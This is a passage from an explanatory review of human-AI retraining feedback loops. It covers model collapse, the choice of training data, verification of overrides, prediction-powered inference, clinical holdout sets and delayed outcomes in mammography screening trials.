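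A global system uses the same training weights for both topics, so changing the weights to improve it on one topic makes it worse on the other. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it always does worse than the local systems on at least one topic. The advantage of the local systems depends on knowing who is informed about each topic. A hospital can reasonably assume that lung specialists know more about lungs, but on a general discussion site it may be hard to tell who knows more.

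### Errors that circulate between people and AI

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, follow errors instead of beliefs. People pass errors to each other and pick up more from AI, and the AI retrains on what people now believe. Bos and Bosi show that the long-run behaviour of a whole network depends on just two numbers, the average error in people's beliefs, E, and the AI's error, Q. Without any filtering of the AI's output,

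E<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − d) × [(1 − μ) × A × E<sub>t</sub> + μ × Q<sub>t</sub>]

Q<sub>t+1</sub> = γ × Q<sub>t</sub> + (1 − γ) × E<sub>t</sub>

Here μ is the share of information that comes from AI, and d is the share of error that people remove by checking or forgetting. A is the factor by which errors grow as people repeat them to each other, and γ is the weight of older data in the AI's training.

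Whether errors die out depends on R = (1 − d) × [(1 − μ) × A + μ]:

1. Suppose that neither error is above some level L. The AI's next error is an average of the two, so it is not above L either. People's next error is at most R × L.
2. If R is below 1, people's error stays below this lower ceiling from then on, and the AI's error falls towards it. Repeating the argument lowers the ceiling again and again, so both errors approach zero.
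3. If R is 1 or more and both errors start at L, neither ever falls below L. If R is above 1, both grow.

The loop is therefore stable exactly when R is below 1. The weight of older data affects only how fast errors shrink or grow. Setting filtering to zero in Bos and Bosi's stability boundary gives the same condition.

In this example, 30% of information comes from AI, people remove 20% of errors per cycle, and γ is one half. People start with no errors, and the AI starts with an error of 10. R is 0.86 when A is 1.1, and 1.08 when A is 1.5.

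| Retrainings | People's error, A = 1.1 | AI's error, A = 1.1 | People's error, A = 1.5 | AI's error, A = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Even in the unstable loop, the AI's error falls for the first three retrainings, because the AI is learning from people who have picked up only part of its error. Someone who measured only the AI's error would see it fall by almost two thirds before it began to rise.

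Bos and Bosi's equations imply that if errors would die out in a society without AI, and people check at least some information, no filtering is needed at any share of AI. They conclude instead that a larger share requires stronger filtering. R is a weighted average of its value without AI, (1 − d) × A, and its value when all information comes from AI, 1 − d. The first is below 1 because errors would die out without AI, and the second is below 1 because people check, so R is also below 1. Their formula for the required filtering rises with the share of AI, but in this case it is always negative, and they count negative values as zero.

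If errors would grow without AI, the conclusion reverses. In the unstable example, people alone would multiply errors by 1.2 per cycle. With 30% of information from AI, removing a third of the AI's error is just enough to stop the growth. At 40%, removing an eighth is enough, and above 50% errors die out without any filtering. Replacing human communication with AI slows the growth because people amplify errors in this model, while the AI only passes them on. The result could be different if the AI also introduced its own errors at every retraining. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI whose error never changes. If that error stayed at 10 in the stable example, people's error would settle at about 6 instead of disappearing.

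The equations are approximations that hold for small errors, so they can show whether errors start to grow but not how large they become. Segregation between groups does not affect the stability condition, but it makes local errors last longer.

### What the theories assume about new evidence

In the aggregator model, nobody observes anything after the first period, so the AI can at best preserve the original observations, which is largely why slow updating does so well. In a hospital, though, new patients and new tests arrive every day. Suppose a new strain of a disease changes the right diagnosis for some symptoms, and doctors notice at once. A system with ρ = 0.1 closes 90% of the gap between its output and the doctors' new view in one period, while one with ρ = 0.9 has closed only 65% of it after ten periods. Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem is therefore a good reason to preserve independent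 observations, but it only weakly supports retraining less often where the facts change.

New evidence takes a different form in each of the other theories. In the agreement protocol, the truth is revealed after every case. In Bos and Bosi's equations, people correct a fixed share of errors in every period, however much they rely on AI. In the theory of knowledge collapse, the amount of new evidence depends on people's effort, which accurate advice can reduce. If reliance on AI made people check less, d in Bos and Bosi's equations would fall as μ rose, and a larger share of AI could make a stable loop unstable after all. With A = 1.1 and μ = 0.3, the loop would become unstable if people removed less than about 7% of errors per cycle instead of 20%.

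## Choosing the data for each retraining

A company that retrains a model on its staff's decisions can train on only the latest decisions, use all those it has collected, add data from outside the loop, keep only decisions that pass a check, or give extra weight to overrides. The choice affects how fast the loop moves and sometimes where it settles. Most of what researchers know about these options comes from studies of generative models trained on text or images made by earlier models, a loop that can run without people.

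### Models that learn from their own output

Suppose a statistician draws n real values from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and uses the bell curve with their mean and variance as the first model. The statistician then draws n values from this model, fits the next model to those values alone, and repeats. Each model's variance is on average (n − 1)/n times the previous one's, because values lie closer to the mean of their own sample than to the mean of the curve they came from. After 20 generations, about 12% of the original variance is left if each generation has 10 values, and about 98% if each has 1,000.

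*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in such a loop shrinks to zero with probability 1 if each generation has at least three values. The model then produces a single value over and over. In the statistician's loop, that value is typically as far from the true mean as one real observation picked at random, so the loop has lost the rest of the information in the original sample.

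Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to *model collapse* with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. In an earlier version of that work, they also trained a small language model repeatedly on its own output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the models' error on real text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's error. Later models produced some text that the first model never would have.

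Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight meanings of the term. Three concern the model's average error on real data: it jumps catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern the model's output: it loses all variety, distinct groups vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or it includes things that never occur in real data. In the eighth, extra training data no longer improve the model at the usual rate. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, but another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

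A hospital may care most about rare cases. Suppose a condition affects 1 patient in 1,000, and each model learns from 1,000 labels that repeat the last model's output. The condition then has a 37% chance of being missing from the next training set. If it is missing, no later model can suggest it. Doctors who examine patients themselves make this loss less likely, because any doctor who recognises the condition puts it back into the data.

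### Keeping the old data

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results assume developers delete all their data after each generation, and that developers don't do this. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, looked at what developers had published about the Llama, GPT and Phi language models. They concluded that developers reuse old data and add newly collected data, and probably train on a sample of the combined data to limit the cost.

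*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two policies in linear regression, where each model learns from labels that earlier models generated. If new labels replace the old ones, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, because each generation adds the same amount of sampling error. If the labels accumulate in equal batches, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its sampling error counts a tenth as much, and its squared error a hundredth as much. The total squared error is then the first batch's squared error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64. Using a larger sample from the latest model alone slows the growth of the error, but the error still grows without limit.

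Accumulating data has a different effect in a loop with people, because each batch contains their judgement as well as the model's. In the appraisal example, the true value is 100 and the loop settles at 110. Training only on the latest entries moves the model from 60 to 108.6 in ten retrainings. If the company keeps everything, and each cycle adds as many records as the first training set had, the model reaches only 83.5 in the same number of retrainings. It still approaches 110, but it takes almost 300 retrainings to pass the true value, compared with five when it trains only on the latest entries.

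Slow change is useful if the first model was good. If the company had paid for a perfect first training set, the model would drift to 109.7 after ten retrainings on the latest entries, but only to 104.7 if the company kept everything. If the first model was bad, keeping everything makes its errors last longer. It also leaves old diagnoses in the training data after medical practice has changed.

### Adding data from outside the loop

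Accumulating a model's own output stops the error from growing, but only new real data can remove the error that was there at the start. Hardt considers a language model that learns the probability of each next word from a mixture of real text and the current model's output. If λ is the share of model text and the supply of both is unlimited, each retraining multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and the real ones by λ. With 10% real text, the gap halves in about seven rounds. With no real text, the model doesn't change. The bell curve collapses only because each generation is fitted to a limited sample.

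Hardt also shows that the gap still shrinks to zero if the developer keeps all earlier text and adds the same mixture in every round, but it can shrink very slowly. After t rounds, the gap is roughly proportional to 1/t<sup>r</sup>, where r is the share of the added text that is real. When r is 10%, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the loop has already run.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, find a similar slowdown with limited samples. They return to the bell curve but add some real values in every round. The statistician keeps all the data and doesn't know which values are real. Any fixed share of real values is enough for the model to approach the truth. If more than half of each new batch is real, the error shrinks as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. If 10% is real, halving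 the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and if 1% is real, it takes about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much. The squared error may also rise before it falls. In their simulation with 10% real data, it first rose by 25%.

They also retrained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. Each new version was better than the first when every batch included some real pictures, though the improvement eventually stopped if their share was small. Without real pictures, the generator never improved on the first version, but its error stayed bounded.

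Knowing which data are real would help a great deal in the slow cases. In the bell-curve simulation with 5% to 10% real values, discarding the generated values would increase the useful data about a thousandfold after a million samples. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) instead weights real and generated data separately, which also requires telling them apart.

An assisted decision resembles Hardt's mixture, with the model's influence on the label (b) in place of λ, so a loop with people can keep changing even when it trains only on the latest decisions. However, each label combines the model's influence with the person's own judgment, so the company can't separate the two by sorting its records.

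The new part of the label is also people's own judgement, which may be wrong. Nothing in Hardt's mixture pulls the model away from the truth, but the appraisers pull it towards 110 in every cycle, so the amount of outside data determines where it settles:

| Share of true values in each training set | Appraisers give the model a weight of 0.7 | Appraisers copy the model exactly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 110 | stays where it starts |
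| 10% | 107.3 | 100 |
| 25% | 104.7 | 100 |
| 50% | 102.3 | 100 |

With true values in the mix, the loop ends closer to the truth if the appraisers just copy the model's estimates. That doesn't make copying a good policy, because the appraisers may know things about individual houses that a small set of true values doesn't cover. But it shows that results about generated text can lead us to overestimate how much outside data helps when people share a bias. Adding old unaided entries that average 110 wouldn't help either, since it would only bring the loop to 110 sooner.

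Data from another organisation's loop can fill gaps, but models have influenced those data too. Vu and colleagues trained three copies of a language model on different subjects, then retrained each on a mixture of its original data and output from all three. When models had generated half the data, the copies improved on subjects they had not originally learned, and their performance on each subject became more similar. Two hospitals that exchange records could similarly learn about each other's specialities, but they might also pick up each other's mistakes and lose a useful source of disagreement.

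### Keeping only decisions that pass a check

A company might train only on decisions that a reviewer approves, that a test confirms, or that staff made with high confidence. This removes some errors, but the selection also affects what the model ends up learning. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts the items that are close enough to its own estimate of the truth, and the next model learns from the accepted items. The paper proves that the model converges to the verifier's estimate as the number of accepted items per round grows. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but does not change the end point.

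A slightly biased check can help at first. The original model makes random errors because its training set was small, and the check removes many of them. After that, the remaining error comes mainly from the check, and further rounds bring the model closer to the check's bias. A company that measured only the first few rounds could easily conclude that the check was working.

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that another network rated most realistic. They measured how much the generated images differed from real ones using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. The best generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filtering, quality fell severely. But the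 network that rated the images had been trained on 60,000 real images, so the gain came from information that the generator lacked. Rating networks trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and with some, quality declined.

In a hospital, biased review of labels and doctors' reliance on the model can reinforce each other. Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms have a clot and half have pneumonia, and that doctors working alone diagnose each in half of cases. Reviewers approve 90% of "clot" labels and 60% of "pneumonia" labels, whether or not they are correct. If doctors ignore the model, 60% of the approved labels are "clot", and a model that learns this proportion stays at 60%. If doctors follow the model in half of cases, the proportion settles at 69%. If they always follow it, the proportion approaches 100%. Halving both approval rates would reduce the number of labels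 but not change these percentages, which depend only on the ratio between the rates.

Agreement with the model is an especially bad test for which decisions to keep. If the company keeps only decisions that match the model's suggestion, every label is the model's own answer, and retraining can never correct the model's mistakes. Selecting decisions by the doctor's confidence causes a milder form of the same problem if doctors are more confident when the model agrees with them.

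Labels confirmed by a test can also mislead, even when they are all true. Suppose 1,000 patients have similar records and half have clots. Doctors scan 60% of the patients with clots, who look more ill, and 20% of the others. That gives 300 scans with a clot and 100 without, so a model trained only on scanned patients would predict a 75% chance of a clot for patients with such records. Scanning a random sample, or everyone in a holdout set, would avoid this bias.

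When people choose what they like, their taste is the check. Wei and colleagues simulated users who at first preferred pictures of aeroplanes. After 20 rounds of retraining on the users' picks, the share of aeroplanes had risen from about 10% to over 95%. The researchers then looked for the cheapest real pictures that would keep four rarer classes at 8% or more of the output each, given that those classes cost 25 to 30 times as much per picture as aeroplanes:

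| Real pictures in the training data | Share of training data | Cost per round | All four classes at 8% or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each class | 50% | 41,000 | no |
| Equal numbers of each class | 80% | 65,600 | yes |
| Chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 44,043 | yes |

Choosing outside data to counteract a known bias therefore took a third less data than adding more of everything. The evidence for these shares comes from the simulation. With the same settings, the paper's proof of a single end point applies only when fewer than about one in ten billion training pictures is generated.

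### Giving overrides more weight

Counting overrides more heavily gives more weight to labels that probably contain people's own judgment, but it does not remove a bias those people share. Suppose 70% of appraisers accept the model's suggestion exactly and 30% enter their own value of 110. Counting each override three times lowers the model's influence on the average label from 0.7 to 0.44. The loop moves faster but still settles at 110, the appraisers' biased value.

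With yes-or-no decisions and a model that learns the majority answer, extra weight can do real damage. In the earlier illustration, where 70% of staff alone are right about the easier types of case and 40% about the harder types, suppose that people switch at Berger and colleagues' rates (34% to right advice, 20% to wrong). The next model then depends on how many times each override counts:

| Type of case | Current model | Decisions that are overrides | Counted once | Counted twice | Counted 3 times | Counted 5 times |
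|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | right | 20% | right | right | right | wrong |
| Easier | wrong | 56% | right | right | right | right |
| Harder | right | 40% | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Harder | wrong | 32% | wrong | wrong | right | right |

Counting overrides twice is worse than counting them once, because the model permanently stops answering correctly on harder types. Counting them three times makes it alternate forever between right and wrong answers on those types, and counting them five times makes it do so on every type.

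A suitable weight for overrides exists only if staff override the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right. They do so on the easier types of case but not on the harder ones, where most staff would get the answer wrong on their own. Before giving overrides extra weight, a company can compare the two rates on verified cases, and it should do this separately for each type.

### Letting the model write the labels

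Human labels are expensive, so a company may let the model label new cases. If the cases don't change, these labels only repeat what the model already predicts. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies what happens when people also adapt to the model, as students might when they tailor their applications to a college's admission system. The college adds its model's labels for past applicants to the training data, along with fewer human labels, and keeps all earlier data.

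In the paper's example, the training set starts with two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four new applicants improve their applications to meet the model's standard. Three are now truly qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. The college also adds one qualified and one unqualified applicant with human labels. Seven of the ten labels are now positive, up from two of four, so the next model is more likely to label an applicant as qualified.

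Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises at every retraining if the model fits its training data perfectly and higher scores indicate better applicants. If there are few enough human labels for each model label, the model eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments, this tended to happen with one human label for every 20 model labels. The share of applicants who are truly qualified may fall, because applicants have less reason to improve when the standard is lower. The college could mistake its rising acceptance rate for a sign of better applicants.

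This mechanism is less dangerous in diagnosis, since patients can't choose whether they have a clot. It matters more in hiring and lending, where people have a reason to learn what the model rewards. Even in a hospital, though, model-written labels take up space in the training data that doctors' independent judgements could have filled, which slows any correction.

### The options compared

The table assumes that the company changes only the training data and that people respond to each model as before. The row on model-written labels applies when those labels greatly outnumber human ones.

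| Training data | Where the loop settles | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest assisted decisions only | Where people's responses lead it, including any bias they share | Fast, and a good start fades quickly | Low, but rare cases may disappear |
| All past data | Usually the same place | Slower with every cycle | Storage and computing; outdated labels remain |
| Fixed share from outside | Closer to the outside data, but not all the way if staff share a bias | Faster than without it, unless old data also accumulate | New verified cases in every cycle |
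| Only decisions that pass a check | Closer to whatever the check favours | Faster with a stricter check of the kind Yi and colleagues study | Reviews or tests, and the loss of rejected decisions |
| Overrides with extra weight | Closer to unaided judgement, or nowhere if answers alternate | Faster | Little money, but a risk to answers that were right |
| Model-written labels | Near where it started, or at accepting everyone if people adapt | Slow without adaptation | Very low per label, but little new information |

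## Telling improvement from decline when the truth is mostly unknown

Whichever data a company retrains on, it needs to know whether its loop is improving. It can't learn this from records of cases, suggestions and decisions alone, however many it has. It must also establish the truth in some cases, but a few hundred may be enough if it chooses them well.

### Why the records can't show the direction

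Records of a model's suggestions and people's final decisions alone cannot show whether people improved on the model. People may have been right every time they overrode it, or the model may have been right in all of those cases, and the records would be the same. If people overrode 10% of suggestions, their decisions could be anywhere from 10 percentage points less accurate than the model's suggestions to 10 points more accurate.

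Records from many cycles don't solve the problem. Suppose that each model copies people's decisions faithfully and that the company observes the overrides in the second column:

| Model | Overrides | Model quality if people are right in every override | Model quality if the model is right in every override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2nd | 5% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3rd | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
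| 4th | 1.25% | 0.775 | 0.425 |

The loop is heading for 0.80 if people are right and for 0.40 if the model is right. In both cases, people increasingly agree with the model, and successive models become more alike. The training loss, which measures how far a new model's answers are from people's decisions, may also fall either way. These trends show that the loop is settling, but they don't show which value it is approaching.

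Agreement with people can even fall because a model has improved. Suppose staff working alone are right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One model is right in the same 80 and 5 more, and another is right in the same 80 and 10 more. The weaker model agrees with staff in 95 cases and the better one in only 90, because every staff error that a model avoids counts as a disagreement. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, in yes-or-no cases, ranking models by their agreement with a judge always reverses their true order if the models are right wherever the judge is right.

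The override rate limits how much the model can improve or decline in each round. If people override 1% of its suggestions and the next model copies their decisions faithfully, that model will be at most one percentage point more or less accurate. But the answers people accept could still be wrong.

### Verifying a random sample of overrides

Sühr and colleagues advise companies to have outside experts confirm diagnoses, or to follow patients up. Doing this for every patient would be expensive, but finding the sign of the human gain takes much less. When a person accepts the model's answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between them. The gain therefore depends only on overrides:

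human gain = override rate × (share of overrides in which the person is right − share in which the model is right).

When a question has only two possible answers, either the person or the model must be right whenever they disagree. If people override 10% of the model's suggestions and are right in 60% of those cases, the model was right in the other 40%, so the overrides raise accuracy by 10% × (60% − 40%) = 2 percentage points.

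To find out whether the gain is positive, the company can verify a random sample of overrides and test whether people were right in more than half of them. The table shows the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. The last column shows how many cases the company would have to draw at random to get that many overrides.

| Overrides in which people are right | Human gain at 10% overrides | Verified overrides needed | Randomly drawn cases needed |
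|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 point | 783 | about 7,830 |
| 60% | 2 points | 194 | about 1,940 |
| 70% | 4 points | 47 | about 470 |

The number of verified overrides needed to detect a gain of a given size grows with the square of the override rate. A one-point gain takes 194 if people override 5% of suggestions, 783 at 10% and about 3,140 at 20%. The method saves little when people change almost every suggestion slightly, as house appraisers might.

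The sample has to be random. If the company checks only the overrides that led to complaints, it will mostly find cases where people were wrong. Whoever determines the correct answer should also not know which answer came from the model.

With more than two possible answers, the person and the model can disagree and both be wrong. If people are right in 45% of overrides, the model in 25% and neither in 30%, the gain at a 10% override rate is again 2 points.

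A positive gain can hide serious harm. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients and override the model 100 times. In 80 of these cases they change "clot" to "pneumonia" and are right in 56. In the other 20 they change "pneumonia" to "clot" and are right in 4. They are right in 60 cases and wrong in 40, so the gain over all 1,000 patients is 2 percentage points. But on balance the overrides avoid 40 false alarms and miss 20 more clots. A hospital should therefore count the two kinds of override separately, which takes a larger sample.

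### Comparing the new model with the old one

The gain predicts the next model's quality only if that model copies people's decisions faithfully. With majority learning, quality may not decline even when the gain is negative, so the company should also compare each new model with the one it would replace.

The company can use the same shortcut by running both models on current cases and verifying a random sample of the cases in which they differ. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) develops this into a full procedure. If the two models differ so rarely that the new one can't be worse by more than a chosen tolerance, the company can release it without verifying anything. Otherwise the company verifies disagreements until it can conclude either that any loss is below the tolerance or that the new model is worse.

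Balachandran tested the procedure on 785 pairs of models by replaying recorded data rather than using live systems. The procedure approved 56% of the harmless updates without any verified labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. It doesn't cover measures that depend on more than the final answer, such as whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate.

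Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. If a company runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate in each of 20 cycles and nothing changes, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per test keeps the overall risk below 5%, but the override check in the earlier example then needs about 370 verified overrides instead of 194. Checking the results repeatedly within a cycle and stopping as soon as they look significant causes the same problem. Balachandran avoids it with confidence intervals that remain valid however often the company checks the results.

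Small losses can also add up. Ten updates that each stay within a tolerance of one point could together lower accuracy by almost ten points. The company can detect this by keeping an early model and comparing it with the newest one on current cases.

### Estimating how good the decisions are

Neither comparison shows how accurate the decisions are overall. If a doctor accepts a model's suggestion of "pneumonia" for a patient with a clot, no override is recorded, and the old and new models may both have made that suggestion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends that, when an automated judge screens a clinical system's outputs, people check the outputs it accepts as well as those it rejects.

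The company needs a random sample of all cases to estimate overall accuracy. If accuracy is around 80%, about 250 verified cases give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and about 680 give 3 points. The company can pool cases from several cycles, but this makes recent changes harder to detect.

Cheap judgements can make the estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small verified sample to correct the average of many cheap judgements. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the basic formula:

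estimate = average cheap judgement + average of (truth − cheap judgement) in the verified sample.

Suppose an AI reviewer rates 86% of 10,000 decisions as correct. In a separate random sample of 400 verified decisions, it rates 85% as correct when only 78% are. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 86% gives an estimate that 79% of the 10,000 decisions are correct. If the reviewer wrongly rated 8% of the verified decisions as correct and 1% as incorrect, the standard error of this estimate is 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 using the 400 verified decisions alone. Adding the reviewer's ratings therefore improves precision about as much as verifying 360 more decisions would.

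The correction works even if the reviewer is biased, as long as the verified cases are a random sample of the cases in question and the reviewer was not trained on them. A reviewer trained on the verified cases will look more accurate on them than elsewhere, and the margin of error will be too small. A company that wants to use its verified cases for both training and correction can divide them into groups and judge each group with a reviewer trained on the other groups.

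Poor judgements can make the basic estimate less precise than using verified cases alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on the judgements, which can be lowered when they are uninformative. This weight is hard to choose well with very few verified cases. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data in which the method helps only if the correlation between judgements and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of verified cases. With 27 verified cases, the threshold is 0.2.

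Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half, however many of the judge's ratings it uses. This limit also applies to human judges. In their experiments, larger savings in labels occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. In a retraining loop, a company might use its staff's final decisions to judge the model. But if staff accept every suggestion, every answer is counted as correct, so their decisions add no information.

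### Holdout sets

A *holdout set* is a randomly chosen group of cases that people decide without the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* proposes holdout sets for risk scores, which hospitals use to decide whom to treat.

They are meant to avoid *naive updating*, in which analysts replace an old score with a new one fitted to records that the old score has influenced. For example, if doctors take high-risk patients off a drug that the old score linked to emergency admissions, a new score based on the original prescriptions will underestimate the drug's danger.

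The effect can persist after the score settles. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, a score of 50% leads to half the full treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. The next score is therefore 30%, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 38%. The score eventually settles at about 36%. It then correctly predicts the risk under the treatment it leads to, but the patient gets less treatment than their untreated risk would justify.

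A better model can make the next update worse, because a more useful score changes treatment more, and the new records then look less like what would have happened without the score.

With a holdout set, the hospital withholds the score for a random group of patients shortly before each update. Doctors treat these patients without a score, and analysts fit the new score using only their data. Patients who had a score but received no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors chose not to treat them.

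#### The size of the group

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women at high risk, but they don't give it to everyone because it has risks of its own. If the group of women who go without the score is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else, but a group that is too large leaves more women than necessary without it.

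In a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, updating every five years involves about 400,000 pregnancies. The best holdout size was 10,271, or about 2.6% of them. Going by the paper's figures, there would be at most a few dozen extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women without a score, out of more than 8,000 expected cases in total. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original patient data, so they estimated how accuracy improves with sample size from synthetic data. Using a second method, they found a best size of 13,313, with almost the same number of expected cases. They advise erring towards a larger group, since harm can rise quickly when the group is too small.

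They also prove that the total cost can grow as slowly as N<sup>2/3</sup>, where N is the number of patients per year. Cost here means the harm in excess of what would occur if doctors always knew each patient's true untreated risk. Ignoring constants, suppose the hospital updates the score k times a year and holds out n patients each time. There are three costs:

- k × n, from patients who go without a score
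- N/n, from errors due to the limited sample
- N/k, from changes in the true risks between updates

If k and n both equal N<sup>1/3</sup>, each cost is N<sup>2/3</sup>. With eight times as many patients, the total cost is then only four times as high. Without a holdout set, the cost grows at least in proportion to N, whether the hospital keeps the old score or updates it naively. To keep the slower growth, the hospital has to update more often as the population grows, because on a fixed schedule the cost due to changing risks alone grows in proportion to N.

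#### The ethical objection

Doctors normally owe each patient the best care available, and a holdout set denies some patients a useful score for the benefit of others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that this seems ethically doubtful. They reply that a holdout set confines the harm to a small group, while the alternatives leave everyone with an inaccurate score. They accept that the method is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

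The reply depends on the claim that there is no good alternative. If a hospital records in detail how doctors responded to each score, it may be able to estimate the untreated risk without withholding scores from any patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that few health systems keep such records.

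Chislett and colleagues compare two real risk scores. SPARRA predicts the risk of emergency admission in Scotland over the next year, and family doctors consider it alongside much other information. Withholding it would probably cause little immediate harm, so a holdout set may be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions for hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to sepsis, which can kill quickly. Withholding these alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, even if patients consented.

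Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the new model. Hospitals could instead choose whole clinics at random, so that all patients of a clinic receive the same care, but choosing this way makes it harder to get a representative group.

#### What a holdout set restores

For a risk score, a holdout set provides real outcomes under ordinary care, but in a loop trained on people's diagnoses it provides only their unaided judgement, which may be wrong. If such a loop has settled at a quality of 0.20 and doctors alone would reach 0.70, retraining on held-out diagnoses would bring a model that copies them faithfully back to 0.70 but no higher.

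Doctors who have used a model for years may have absorbed its biases, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, so even their unaided judgement may have changed.

A random holdout set can also show whether the model helps. The company verifies a random sample of decisions made with the model and another of decisions made without it. This takes many more labels than the override check because the two samples contain different cases. Detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy would take about 1,250 verified cases in each sample. If staff record an answer before seeing the model's suggestion, the company can instead verify only the cases in which they changed their answer. However, staff may put less effort into a first answer when they know a suggestion will follow.

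### When the truth arrives late

Sometimes a company can learn the truth just by waiting. In breast cancer screening, doctors diagnose some cancers, called *interval cancers*, between a clear result and the next screening. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* therefore counts a woman as free of cancer only if she has no diagnosis for 24 months.

Judging a model before then can be misleading. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 2,033 cancers among women screened in southern Denmark, of which 27.4% were interval cancers. The study compared an AI system with the radiologists who read each mammogram first:

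| | AI system | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 1,166 | 1,252 |
| Interval cancers | 126 | 39 |
| Total recognised | 1,292 | 1,291 |

The totals match because the researchers chose the AI's threshold so that they would. But judged only on the cancers found at screening, the AI would have appeared to miss 86 more than the radiologists did. That comparison favoured the radiologists because their own readings helped determine which cancers screening found.

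The Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) shows how long the wait can be. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, but could not show how many cancers each method had missed.

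The results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, three years after the last woman joined the trial. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that AI support did not raise the rate by more than the trial's margin of 20%, but it did not show that AI support lowered the rate. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. A company that retrained its model every year would have replaced the tested version several times before these results appeared.

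To compare model versions fairly on late outcomes, the company should follow each version's cases for the same length of time. A biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks, but confirming its absence takes two years, so cancers are overrepresented among recent cases with a known truth. The company can also run its newest model on old cases whose truth is now known, if the model did not train on them. This tests only the model, not the decisions people would make with it.

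A late diagnosis doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. In Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. They sorted the cases into missed cancers, minimal signs, and no visible signs of cancer. If a company counts every interval cancer as an error, it will blame the model or the staff for missing cancers that were not yet visible.

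### When experts supply the truth

When no test or later outcome is available, a company may ask a panel of experts to decide. Whether the experts' mistakes distort the audit depends on whom the mistakes favour.

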